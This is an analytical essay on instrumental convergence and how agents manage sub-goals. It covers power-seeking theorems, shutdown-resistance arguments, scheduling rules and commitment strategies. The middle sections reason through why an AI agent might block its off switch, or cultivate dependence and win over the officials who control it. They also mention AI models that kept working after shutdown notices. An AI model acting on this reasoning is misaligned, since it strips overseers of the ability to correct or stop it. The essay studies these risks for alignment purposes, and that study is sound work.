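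Sia tends to keep her desires because doing so leaves her more options. Suppose she can choose between prizes A and B if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take A if she lets someone change them. There are three possible futures, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three. She likes later choices for the same reason. If she can either take today's prize and end the game or wait and choose from four others, today's prize is the best only one time in five.

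Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, technology or resources. He illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or she can pull the trigger and run a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible futures, and Sia is drawn to having more choices, so a randomly drawn Sia will probably risk her life and play.

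The game produces this result because the safe option leaves her with no further decisions. In most real situations, an agent that survives has more choices ahead of it than one that dies. Gallow accepts that survival and later choices can go together but insists that one has to check whether they do in each decision.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree more deeply about what the agent cares about. Gallow lets Sia care about the whole course of events, including how she gets her results. If she is calculating the digits of pi, she may dislike stopping to seize a power station, even if the power would give her more digits in the end. Tarsney assumes that an agent cares only about final outcomes, and that several routes may lead to the same outcome. Money and energy can then help the agent reach whichever outcome it likes best.

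Tarsney's assumption fits most agents that clearly have a goal. A paperclip maker is indifferent between two futures that have the same number of paperclips and differ only in which hand it used. Sia would give those two futures unrelated values, so it hardly seems to be pursuing anything. Gallow can fairly answer that ruling out such agents means assuming something about an agent's goals. The convergence thesis needs at least the assumption that the agent cares mainly about results and not much about how it gets them. Tarsney thinks the thesis may survive some exceptions, since an agent with unknown preferences is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it.

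### Ranking power without knowing the goal

Whether agents with unknown goals would choose power depends on what power is. Tarsney takes it to be the ability to influence which outcomes occur. He describes an agent's position by listing every set of probabilities it could give to the possible outcomes from there. He then considers an agent with a random utility function. The random process favors no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Tarsney shows how often such an agent would choose position A over position B:

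| How A compares with B | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B offers and something more | A more often than B |
| A extends B's options in every direction | A, almost certainly |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes trade places | A at least as often as B |
| A extends B's options in every direction once some outcomes trade places | A more often than B |

One position extends another in every direction if the agent can take any option the other offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The agent can then always do slightly better, whatever it prefers. Money would extend an agent's position in this way if it were useful for everything. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it.

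In practice, though, nearly every action opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others.

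An agent that is easy to please might value three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 if it can instead raise the chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it can rule out a bad outcome, and 1/2 if it can instead raise the chance of the one it wants. The two agents therefore prefer different positions, so we need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts its behavior.

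The difficulty does not arise with absolute power. An agent that has it can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small difference to its expected utility. An agent may also accept a large risk to gain such power. Suppose its favorite outcome is worth 1, its present prospects are worth 0.3, and a failed bid for power would leave it with 0. It will make the bid whenever the chance of success is above 30 per cent. If its present prospects were worth 0.95, it would need a chance above 95 per cent.

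Convergence is therefore a better guide to how an agent will behave when it has a real chance of near-total control than when it is one of many strong rivals. An agent that seeks power among strong rivals runs great risks and gives up other things, such as a quiet private life. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one usually gains power by reducing another's.

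### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would help an agent and concludes that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, that agents are likely to pursue such things so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

He uses money to show how much the claims differ. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, and not only because they expect to fail. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he does not try to become one because the money would not be worth the time it took to get.

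The natural reply is that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of final goals that a machine might not have. Bostrom's example is a machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that brings it more digits, and turns on them as soon as it expects more from destroying them. Thorstad's example shows that other final goals can limit how far an agent pursues a sub-goal, but not that a powerful AI would have such goals.

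Thorstad agrees that this is the real issue, but he thinks people who fear catastrophe have to argue for their answer. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically have the wrong goals but would be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent must care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that their loss hardly counts. He doubts that training would often give such priorities to a system that understands morality as well as today's language models do. However, understanding a moral rule is weaker evidence of good goals than following it under temptation.

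He also denies that counting possible goals settles the matter. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he helps her across the street, though he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging his values among these options would make him a criminal. But his kindness is not just luck, because his values came from his upbringing and experience. Adding more terrible options to the list does not make him more likely to choose one.

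This is a strong objection to anyone who treats the theorems as forecasts. The theorems describe an agent whose goals are almost entirely unknown, while developers know something about the goals of the agents they train. But developers can also be badly wrong, as the key-collecting agent in the maze shows. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, but he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

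### Survival and the off switch

Survival is the sub-goal that seems hardest to dispute, since an agent that is off can do nothing more for its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the same distinctions to survival. Even if survival would help with one of an agent's goals, it might not help with all of them taken together. For example, a machine that wants both to finish its work and to respect people's wishes might do worse overall by staying on against orders. Fears of catastrophe also depend on the agent resisting shutdown when its actions are about to cause one, and at that point stopping would serve many final goals better.

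The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that certain agents will nearly always interfere with an off switch. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
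- It prefers a higher chance of something better.
- It does not mind when probability moves between prospects it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button and not about the tampering itself.

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 4. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5, so the agent's expected value is 7. Blocking the button lowers that probability to 0.1 and raises the expected value to 9.4. Trying to get the button pressed raises the probability to 0.9 and lowers the expected value to 4.6. The agent therefore blocks the button. If being off were worth more than staying on, it would try to get the button pressed. It would leave the button alone only if both were worth the same to it.

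Thorstad objects only to the last of the six assumptions, which he thinks becomes implausible once a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose it convinces the agent that staying on carries a 20 per cent risk of a disaster the agent values at −100. Staying on is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while being off is still worth 4, so the agent will want someone to press the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the button after such a request, whatever the consequences, which would make the last assumption false.

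This works only if the agent considers the disaster bad or cares what people want. When someone tells a paperclip machine to stop, the machine may learn that people are alarmed, but not that stopping would produce more paperclips. Thorstad would reply that nobody has shown that advanced AI will be so indifferent.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that trained agents can tend to avoid shutdown in new situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in the states it met in training. If a reward function favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that is at least as likely. This second function favors staying on if the agent hardly discounts the future. More such states allow more swaps, so the agent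 becomes less likely to favor shutdown as their number grows.

Thorstad replies that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. The maze experiment partly supports him. In unfamiliar mazes, the agent went for the keys, as had worked in training, rather than behaving as if it had a randomly chosen goal. But its designers wanted something else, so an agent may carry a lesson into new situations and still have learned the wrong one. In tests, some AI models have kept working after a shutdown notice, though clearer instructions removed or greatly reduced this behavior.

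Clark argues that human control gives many agents the same incentive to avoid being overridden, whatever their goals. The argument concerns an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, so the possibility of an override only reduces what it expects to achieve. In a simple version, the reduction is the chance of an override multiplied by what the agent expects to lose from one. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if people leave it alone and 20 if they override it. With a 10 per cent chance of an override, it expects 92 units, 8 fewer than if an override were impossible. Halving the chance would gain it 4 units, whether it is making paperclips or proving theorems.

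This lets Clark reply to Gallow without relying on randomly drawn goals. A shutdown after six months sets back any goal that requires a year of continued work. Clark concedes that this shows only that an incentive exists, not how strong it is.

The incentive would remain even if the agent's goal were human welfare. Such an agent would not wipe out humanity, since that would defeat its goal, but it could make people so dependent on it that they would never dare to switch it off, or win over the few officials who control the switch. Even if those officials suffered for it, they would be so few that their suffering would barely reduce the total welfare the agent is trying to increase.

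The argument does not apply to an agent that is unsure whether it has the right goal or is pursuing it competently. An override could save such an agent from a mistake, so it may prefer to leave people in control, provided that it judges its own uncertainty well and that people use the override sensibly. Even an agent with a settled goal will tolerate its overseers if every way of weakening their control would hinder its goal more than help it. In Clark's terms, such an agent has a regret instead of an incentive.

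## How does a capable agent divide its time and effort among sub-goals?

An agent whose final goal never changes still has to take up new sub-goals as its situation changes. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, gives the example of a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet. When it detects an approaching sandstorm, it should look for shelter, and when the storm has passed, it can go back to exploring. Its designers could not just give it the goal of avoiding every sandstorm, because the first storm that caught it in the open would make that goal unattainable, and the rover should still try to avoid the next one.

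The rover also has to charge its battery, plan its route and look after its instruments, and it cannot do all of this at once. Even with a single final goal, it needs a way to decide how long to spend on each sub-goal and which to pursue first.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) studied how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, a constant problem in planning large operations. When each extra hour on a task helps less than the hour before, an agent should move time between tasks until the last hour spent on each does equal good.

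For example, a student with six hours to revise for an exam in history and chemistry wants only the highest total mark. Her first five hours of history would add 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 marks in turn, and her first four hours of chemistry would add 7, 5, 3 and 1. She does best with four hours of history and two of chemistry, which add 40 marks. Moving an hour from history to chemistry would lose 4 marks and gain 3, and moving one the other way would lose 5 and gain 2. If she could divide her time more finely, she could make the last minutes spent on each subject equally useful.

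She can find this division by always spending the next hour on the subject where it is most useful. If she does this, she starts with history and changes subject four times, although she wants the same thing throughout.

This method can fail when a task yields its benefit only near the end. Suppose the student could also write an essay that takes three hours and earns 30 marks, but only if she finishes it. The first hour would add no marks, so under this method she would never start. But if she spent three hours on the essay, two on history and one on chemistry, she would earn 55 marks. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* extends the method to tasks like this, where later effort can be worth more than earlier effort.

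Moving between tasks also takes time. Suppose a woman picking berries from a bush has 10 after one minute, 20 after four and 30 after nine. If the next bush is four minutes' walk away, she should stay for four minutes, which gets her 20 berries every eight minutes. If the bushes are nine minutes apart, she should stay for nine. In both cases she leaves when her current rate of picking has fallen to her average rate, including the walk. This rule is called the marginal value theorem. *Proving the marginal value theorem* (Stone, 2022) proves it for cases where moving takes a fixed amount of time and staying longer always brings in more, but at a falling rate.

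### Choosing what to do first

An agent that will finish all its tasks anyway still has to put them in order. Suppose a factory has three broken machines and one mechanic. The press takes three hours to mend and costs the factory 6 boxes of paperclips for every hour it is out of use. The cutter takes one hour and costs 4 boxes an hour, and the packer takes two hours and costs 2. The mechanic wants to minimize the total loss:

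Σ wⱼ × Cⱼ

Here wⱼ is the hourly cost of leaving task j unfinished, and Cⱼ is the time at which she finishes it. Smith proved in 1956 that the best order is found by dividing each task's hourly cost by its length and doing the tasks from highest result to lowest, as Skutella explains in *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*. The cutter scores 4, the press 2 and the packer 1.

| Order of repair | Boxes lost |
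|---|---|
| Cutter, press, packer (Smith's rule) | 40 |
| Press, cutter, packer (costliest fault first) | 46 |
| Cutter, packer, press (shortest repair first) | 46 |
| Packer, press, cutter | 58 |

If the mechanic mends the press before the cutter, the cutter waits three extra hours at 4 boxes an hour, a loss of 12 boxes. If she mends the cutter first, the press waits one extra hour, a loss of only 6. Swapping any two neighboring tasks that are in the wrong order reduces the loss in the same way, so no other order loses fewer boxes than Smith's.

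If several identical workers share the tasks, the rule may not produce the best schedule, but the total weighted completion time is at most about 21 per cent above the minimum, according to *WSRPT is 1.2259-competitive for Weighted Completion Time Scheduling* (Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn, 2023).

Instrumental goals often have to come before the goals they serve, which complicates the ranking. Suppose a furnace fault is losing 10 boxes an hour, and the mechanic must spend an hour clearing a passage before she can spend another hour fixing it. Scored alone, clearing the passage would rank last because it saves no boxes. But the two jobs together take two hours and stop that loss, so their combined score is 10 divided by 2, or 5. She should therefore clear the passage and fix the furnace before she works on the cutter.

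A simple chain like this is easy to handle, but large networks of tasks are not. Paes Leme and Shmoys note in *A Simpler Primal-Dual Proof of Lawler's Algorithm* that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fast methods exist for some kinds of network, including those built by joining groups of tasks end to end or side by side. For other networks, even a very capable agent may have to accept a good order instead of the best one.

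### Sub-goals that interfere with one another

Smith's rule assumes that doing one task does not change the value or length of another. When tasks do interact, making the best choice on each question separately can produce a poor plan. Pollock gives the example of a delivery robot with a parcel to deliver and a low battery. If the robot considers only which to do first, it should recharge. But the cheapest charging station is across town, where the robot has other errands that could take all afternoon. It may do better to deliver the parcel before going there, or to pay more for a nearer station.

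No real agent can solve this by planning everything together. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to prepare for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe (about 10⁷⁸, by the estimate Pollock cites).

He proposes that an agent make small plans and merge those it adopts into a master plan. The agent then judges a new plan by whether adding it would raise the master plan's expected value. For example, a plan to recharge a battery is worth much less if the agent already plans to replace the battery soon. An agent that improves its plan one piece at a time may miss a better plan that would require several changes at once, but any agent with limited time to think has to accept that risk.

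### Building first and producing later

Some sub-goals are worth pursuing only for a while. Suppose a machine has ten days to make as many boxes of paperclips as it can. It can make one box a day at the start, and each day it spends building equipment adds one box to its output on every later production day. If it builds for the first k days and produces for the rest, its total output is:

(10 − k) × (1 + k)

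| Days spent building | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes made | 10 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

If the machine spends the first day building equipment, it gives up one box that day and gains one on each of the nine days left. Building on the fifth day gives up five boxes and gains five, so the total is the same whether or not the machine builds that day. Building on the sixth day would give up six boxes and gain only four. The machine therefore builds equipment for the first four or five days and then stops.

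The machine spends the third day building equipment and the seventh making paperclips. Its final goal is the same on both days, but by the seventh too little time remains for new equipment to make up for the time spent building it.

When the machine should stop building depends heavily on how much time it has and how quickly building raises its output. With 100 days, it should build for 49 or 50. If each day of building doubled its daily output, it should build for eight or nine days out of ten, and could then make 512 boxes in the time left. An agent whose resources grow in this way may spend nearly all its time acquiring more of them. It would eventually stop, but anyone who needed the same resources in the meantime might have to go without.

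### Putting things off forever

The machine stops building because its time is running out, but an agent without a deadline may never have a reason to stop. Pollock posed this problem in 1983 with a puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever.

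Suppose a wine is worth n after n years. Whatever year the owner chooses, the next would be better, but if he always waits, he gets nothing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a similar case with a worse outcome. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, and when he is about to leave Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Because each new deal looks good, he keeps accepting and spends eternity in Hell.

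They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. But avoiding this mistake does not settle when the wine's owner should drink. No year is best, so they think one can only rank the choices, where ten years is better than nine and nine is better than eight. The problem is milder if the wine's value levels off. If it were worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n years, ten years would bring the owner within a thousandth of the limit, so waiting longer could hardly matter.

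Philosophers disagree about whether any choice in such a case is rational. Tucker reports in *How to Think About Satisficing* that many, including Pollock, think a person may rationally settle for some very high value. Roy Sorensen holds that every choice is irrational because a better one was always available. His view is hard to accept as advice, because it implies that the owner who drinks at once and the one who waits a thousand years are both irrational, and it leaves neither of them a rational alternative.

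The owner could escape the problem by binding himself now to open the bottle in year 50. An intention that he can revise may not be enough, because in year 50 he will again see that one more year would improve the wine. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that some perfectly rational agents come to ruin only because they cannot bind themselves. A critic can reply that if a way of choosing ruins these agents, it is a bad way for them to choose. The question of how long an agent should keep to a plan also arises in cases without infinities.

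An agent can put off acting on a goal forever, even when it gains nothing by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. They imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it eventually. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

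The agent goes wrong by assuming that anything its later selves can prove is true, even though they use the same proof system as it does. Theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a system containing this assumption about itself is inconsistent. Without the assumption, the agent presses the button, but it can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program, because it can't show that the changed version will reason correctly.

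Fallenstein and Soares offer only partial solutions. In one solution, each new version of the agent uses a weaker system of proof than the last, so an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times. Another solution allows rewrites to continue indefinitely if later rewards count for less. The distant future then adds so little to the total that the agent can check the claims it needs over finite stretches of time. Discounting later rewards also gives the agent in the button example a direct reason to act, because a later press is worth less to it.

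### The price of self-preservation

Danger can end the waiting too. Suppose something may destroy the wine's owner before he opens the bottle, with a 10 per cent chance each year. If he plans to open it after n years, its expected value is:

n × 0.9ⁿ

After nine years the wine is worth 9. If he waits another year, he has a 90 per cent chance of getting 10, which is also worth 9 on average. Waiting is better before that point and worse once ten years have passed. So he should plan to open the bottle after nine or ten years, a plan with an expected value of about 3.5 at the start.

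If he could reduce the risk to 5 per cent a year, he should open the bottle in year 19 or 20, and the plan would be worth about 7.2. That is about 3.7 more than the plan at the higher risk, in the same units as the wine, so he should give up at most that much at the start for the extra safety. If getting a guard meant giving up 4, he should accept the higher risk and drink earlier, even though self-preservation is useful to him.

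The value of reducing the risk changes as he gets closer to his goal. In year 9, the same reduction is worth about 2.4 to him, because he can already open a wine worth 9. In year 15 it is worth about 0.5, and in year 19 nothing. The value also depends on his patience. If he counted each year's delay as a further loss of 10 per cent, the reduction would be worth no more than 0.6 to him at the start.

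In other cases, there is no limit to the price worth paying for safety. If he could remove the risk entirely, any finite price would be worth paying, because he would be back in Pollock's puzzle, with no best year to drink the wine. He would also have reason to keep waiting despite the risk if the wine improved fast enough. If its value doubled every year, its expected value would still grow by 80 per cent a year at a 10 per cent annual risk.

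An agent that resists being switched off is also giving up resources for safety. It should stop when further protection would hurt its final goal more than help it. However, this rule limits only what the agent itself gives up, not what it takes from people it does not care about.

### Why a ranking is not enough

So far the agent has known its tasks in advance. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how a mind that can attend to only a few things at a time can serve many needs in an unpredictable world. Such a mind first needs ways to stop working on a sub-goal, or it would never move on to another. Simon listed four. It can stop when it has achieved the sub-goal, done well enough, used up a certain amount of time, or tried a set of methods without success. The time limit would keep the wine's owner from waiting forever, although no particular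 limit would be best.

An agent can put new goals in a queue or give each one a regular time slot, as people do with sleep. A single goal can also include several requirements. A chess program can look for an attack while keeping its own pieces safe, and a hungry man usually wants food he can get legally and eat politely. Simon thought the programs of his day looked single-minded, in the sense of serving one goal, largely because their designers had given them oversimplified tests of success.

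A queue works if needs take up only a small part of the available time and arise well before they become critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food. When several tasks have deadlines and there is time for all of them, doing the one with the earliest deadline first will meet every deadline. But a queue fails when a need can't wait, as when a person hears a car coming and has to get out of the way immediately.

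Simon concluded that such a mind needs an interrupt system. The system must watch for urgent conditions almost continuously while other work goes on, and it must be able to set that work aside, either temporarily or for good. Each bodily need has a threshold at which it becomes urgent enough to interrupt. Needs usually build up faster when the body stores little of what satisfies them.

Results on scheduling suggest how much interruption can help. Suppose the mechanic begins a ten-hour overhaul, and the factory loses 1 box for each hour the overhaul remains unfinished. After an hour, a furnace breaks down. It takes an hour to mend, and the factory loses 50 boxes for each hour it is broken. The factory loses 510 boxes in total if she has to finish the overhaul first, but 61 if she can mend the furnace immediately and then resume the overhaul.

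*Online Scheduling of a Single Machine to Minimize Total Weighted Completion Time* proves that when tasks arrive unexpectedly and the agent cannot interrupt its work, a modified form of Smith's rule keeps the total loss from unfinished tasks to at most twice that of the best schedule made with full foresight. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss relative to that schedule. If the agent can interrupt its work, it can rank tasks by the loss each causes per hour, divided by the time it still needs. Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn prove that the total loss is then at most about 23 per cent higher than under the best schedule. These are worst-case guarantees, so the benefit of being able to interrupt work may be smaller in ordinary conditions.

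Simon linked the interrupt system to emotion. A sudden loud noise replaces a person's current goals with new ones and prepares the body for action. He thought such interruptions produced much of what we call emotional behavior. They usually help, but if the alarm is intense and does not stop, it can keep interrupting the response it set off and prevent the person from dealing with the danger.

Practice reduces the need for interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road. A skilled cyclist can do both at once because she no longer has to stop talking to keep her balance.

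Progress and deadlines also affect when to switch. When the mechanic starts on the press, the job needs three hours and scores 2, so she should switch to a broken cutter that scores 4. After two hours of work, the press needs only one more hour and scores 6, so she should finish it first. People with a distant deadline often do most of the work just before it. This can be reasonable if finishing early brings no reward and effort seems less unpleasant the further away it is, but it leaves no time for interruptions near the end.

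Switching between goals also creates difficulties for people. Psychologists have often described memory for goals as a stack, in which a suspended goal waits until the person returns to it. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) instead proposes a model in which goals are ordinary memories. In this model, old goals interfere with the current one, a new goal takes time to form, and a person relies on cues to recall an earlier goal.

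The time lost in switching can change which task should come first. Suppose the cutter breaks when the mechanic has been working on the press for an hour and has two hours of work left. Switching would save 8 boxes at the cutter and lose 6 at the press, so she should switch. But if she would need an extra half hour to find her place again, the loss at the press would rise to 9 boxes, and she should finish the press first.

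## When should an agent stick to a sub-goal, and when should it drop it?

A mechanic with two broken machines can quickly decide which to fix first. If she has thirty, and new faults appear every hour, she could spend the whole day revising her schedule and fix nothing. At some point she has to pick a job and stop reconsidering whether it is the best one.

### Treating some choices as settled

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around an agent's need to treat some choices as settled. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that an agent takes time to calculate its best act, and that the world may change in the meantime. Settling some choices saves time. Once a woman has decided to attend a meeting, she only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would make her miss it, and plan the rest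 of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

An agent's plans can stay incomplete until she needs the details. She might decide to buy a book without deciding how to get to the shop or how to pay. If she also plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still pay for the book by card. The two plans would conflict if she had already decided to pay for the book in cash.

An intention in this sense is more than a desire. A man may want to spend Saturday at the beach and also to spend it mending the roof, but once he intends to mend the roof, he stops weighing the two options. Computer scientists turned this idea into the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Some philosophers think intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration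 in Artificial Agents*, replies that a designer doesn't need to settle this, because intentions serve a distinct function in the program either way.

Rao and Georgeff gave the model a precise logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). They represent the future as a tree whose branches are the agent's choices. An agent's desires may conflict, but its goals must be consistent with one another, and it must believe they are possible. It can intend only its goals, and it need not intend the side effects. For example, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain it will hurt, without intending the pain.

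### Three commitment strategies

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, analyzed intention by specifying when an agent may drop its goals. An agent with what they call "fanatical" commitment keeps a goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
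|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved what it intended |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

Suppose a man intends to take a ferry to an island to see his aunt. If he gets there, he drops the intention under all three strategies. But suppose a storm wrecks the ferry and he knows that no other boat will sail. If he is blindly committed, he goes on waiting at the quay. If he is single-minded or open-minded, he goes home. (The open-minded man goes home because, in this model, nobody can have a goal he believes to be impossible.)

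Now suppose the ferry is running, but his aunt phones to say that she is on the mainland, so he no longer wants to go to the island. The blindly committed man and the single-minded man still sail because the crossing is possible, while the open-minded man stays to meet his aunt.

The names are misleading, because Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent does give up a hopeless sub-goal. The blind agent is closer to one that never does, like the driver who hears that the supermarket's chocolate is gone, believes it, and drives on. Even Cohen and Levesque's "fanatic" gives up hopeless sub-goals, since it is a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true.

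Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. This is weak support for blind commitment, because the proof assumes that every agent eventually drops each of its intentions. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing it has succeeded, so the assumption rules out agents that hold an intention forever. The agent's belief could also be false, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

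They therefore prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if, at every step, it does something it intends to do and still believes success is possible. If its beliefs are also true, it will actually succeed.

This helps with a puzzle about Little Nell, a heroine tied to a railway track. Her rescuer plans to save her, concludes that she will therefore be safe, and drops the plan as unnecessary. In Rao and Georgeff's model, the rescuer can see that she will be safe only if he carries out his intention, so he has no reason to drop it.

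### When there is another way to the goal

An agent can use different strategies for means and ends. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It may change its ends, but it does not reconsider a means it has chosen as long as that means remains possible.

This can make an agent hold on to a sub-goal for too long. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, imagine a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that soda is sold out, though the shop has bottled water. An agent written in one existing programming language might give up on quenching its thirst, while an agent written in another might wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, since buying soda is still possible.

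Sardina and Padgham want the agent to give up on the soda and buy water. In their language, an agent drops a blocked plan if it can act on another plan for the same goal. If the shop has no water either, the agent keeps its original plan, because the soda may still arrive and giving up would gain it nothing. How firmly an agent should hold a sub-goal therefore depends partly on whether it has another way to achieve the goal that the sub-goal serves.

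### Caution and boldness

A better option may turn up while a sub-goal is still achievable and useful. An agent that investigated every such option would lose the time that its plans were meant to save. Bratman and colleagues propose a filter that normally discards options incompatible with the agent's plans, and an override that lets through those that look important enough. The override only makes the agent compare the new option with what it already intends to do, so the agent may still keep its plan.

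They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it ignores the new option. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube because she assumes the old one has burned out. The table shows what might happen when she arrives.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, turns it up | Yes, it is much cheaper than a new tube |
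| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A different spare tube, worse than hers | Ignores it | Yes |
| A different spare, slightly better and easy to compare | Ignores it | No |
| A different spare, slightly better but slow to compare | Ignores it | Yes, comparing them would have delayed important work |

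In the last case, Rosie is right to install the tube even though it is the worse one. Reconsidering is worthwhile when the chance of finding an improvement, multiplied by its size, outweighs the time and effort of looking. Suppose that comparing two tubes takes five minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of saving 20 minutes of later work. The comparison saves two minutes on average, less than the five it takes, so Rosie should skip it.

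Rosie rarely knows these numbers without doing the thinking she is trying to avoid, so she has to rely on rules of thumb. If tubes are expensive, she might reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to fitting a new one. If two kinds of tube are nearly the same, she might always use the one she brought. Each rule will sometimes be wrong, and adjusting it so that she misses fewer worthwhile changes will make her reconsider needlessly more often, and vice versa.

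People, too, often stick to a plan without deciding to. Bratman argues that this can be rational when it comes from a habit that works well overall. A shopper who never reconsiders small purchases will miss a few bargains, but the time and effort she saves may be worth far more. Critics of a similar view in ethics use the term "rule-worship" for following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman tries to avoid this objection by limiting his argument to cases where the agent does not stop to deliberate.

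### Experiments in the Tileworld

Experiments can partly answer how much an agent gains from commitment. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), where the agent only had to walk to a hole to fill it. Holes appeared and vanished during the game. The agent always knew where they were, but it planned a route to only one at a time.

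Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that made a new plan after every step, after every four steps, or only after finishing the old plan. They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score, and ran five games for each data point.

Replanning often slows an agent down but lets it drop a lost goal sooner. Suppose a hole is eight steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps. If nothing changes, an agent that plans once arrives after 10 units of time, one that plans every four steps takes 12, and one that plans before every step takes 24. If the hole vanishes after three steps, the agent that planned once walks five more steps to an empty square, while the one that plans before every step changes course before taking another.

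In the results, bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning took a long time or the world changed slowly, but cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned early only if its target hole disappeared. It did better than the more cautious agents in every condition. This agent is single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it keeps its sub-goal until it achieves it or no longer can. An ordinary bold agent, which keeps walking toward a hole that has disappeared, behaves more like a blindly committed one. So the experiment supports persistence only when combined with a quick check that the sub-goal is still possible.

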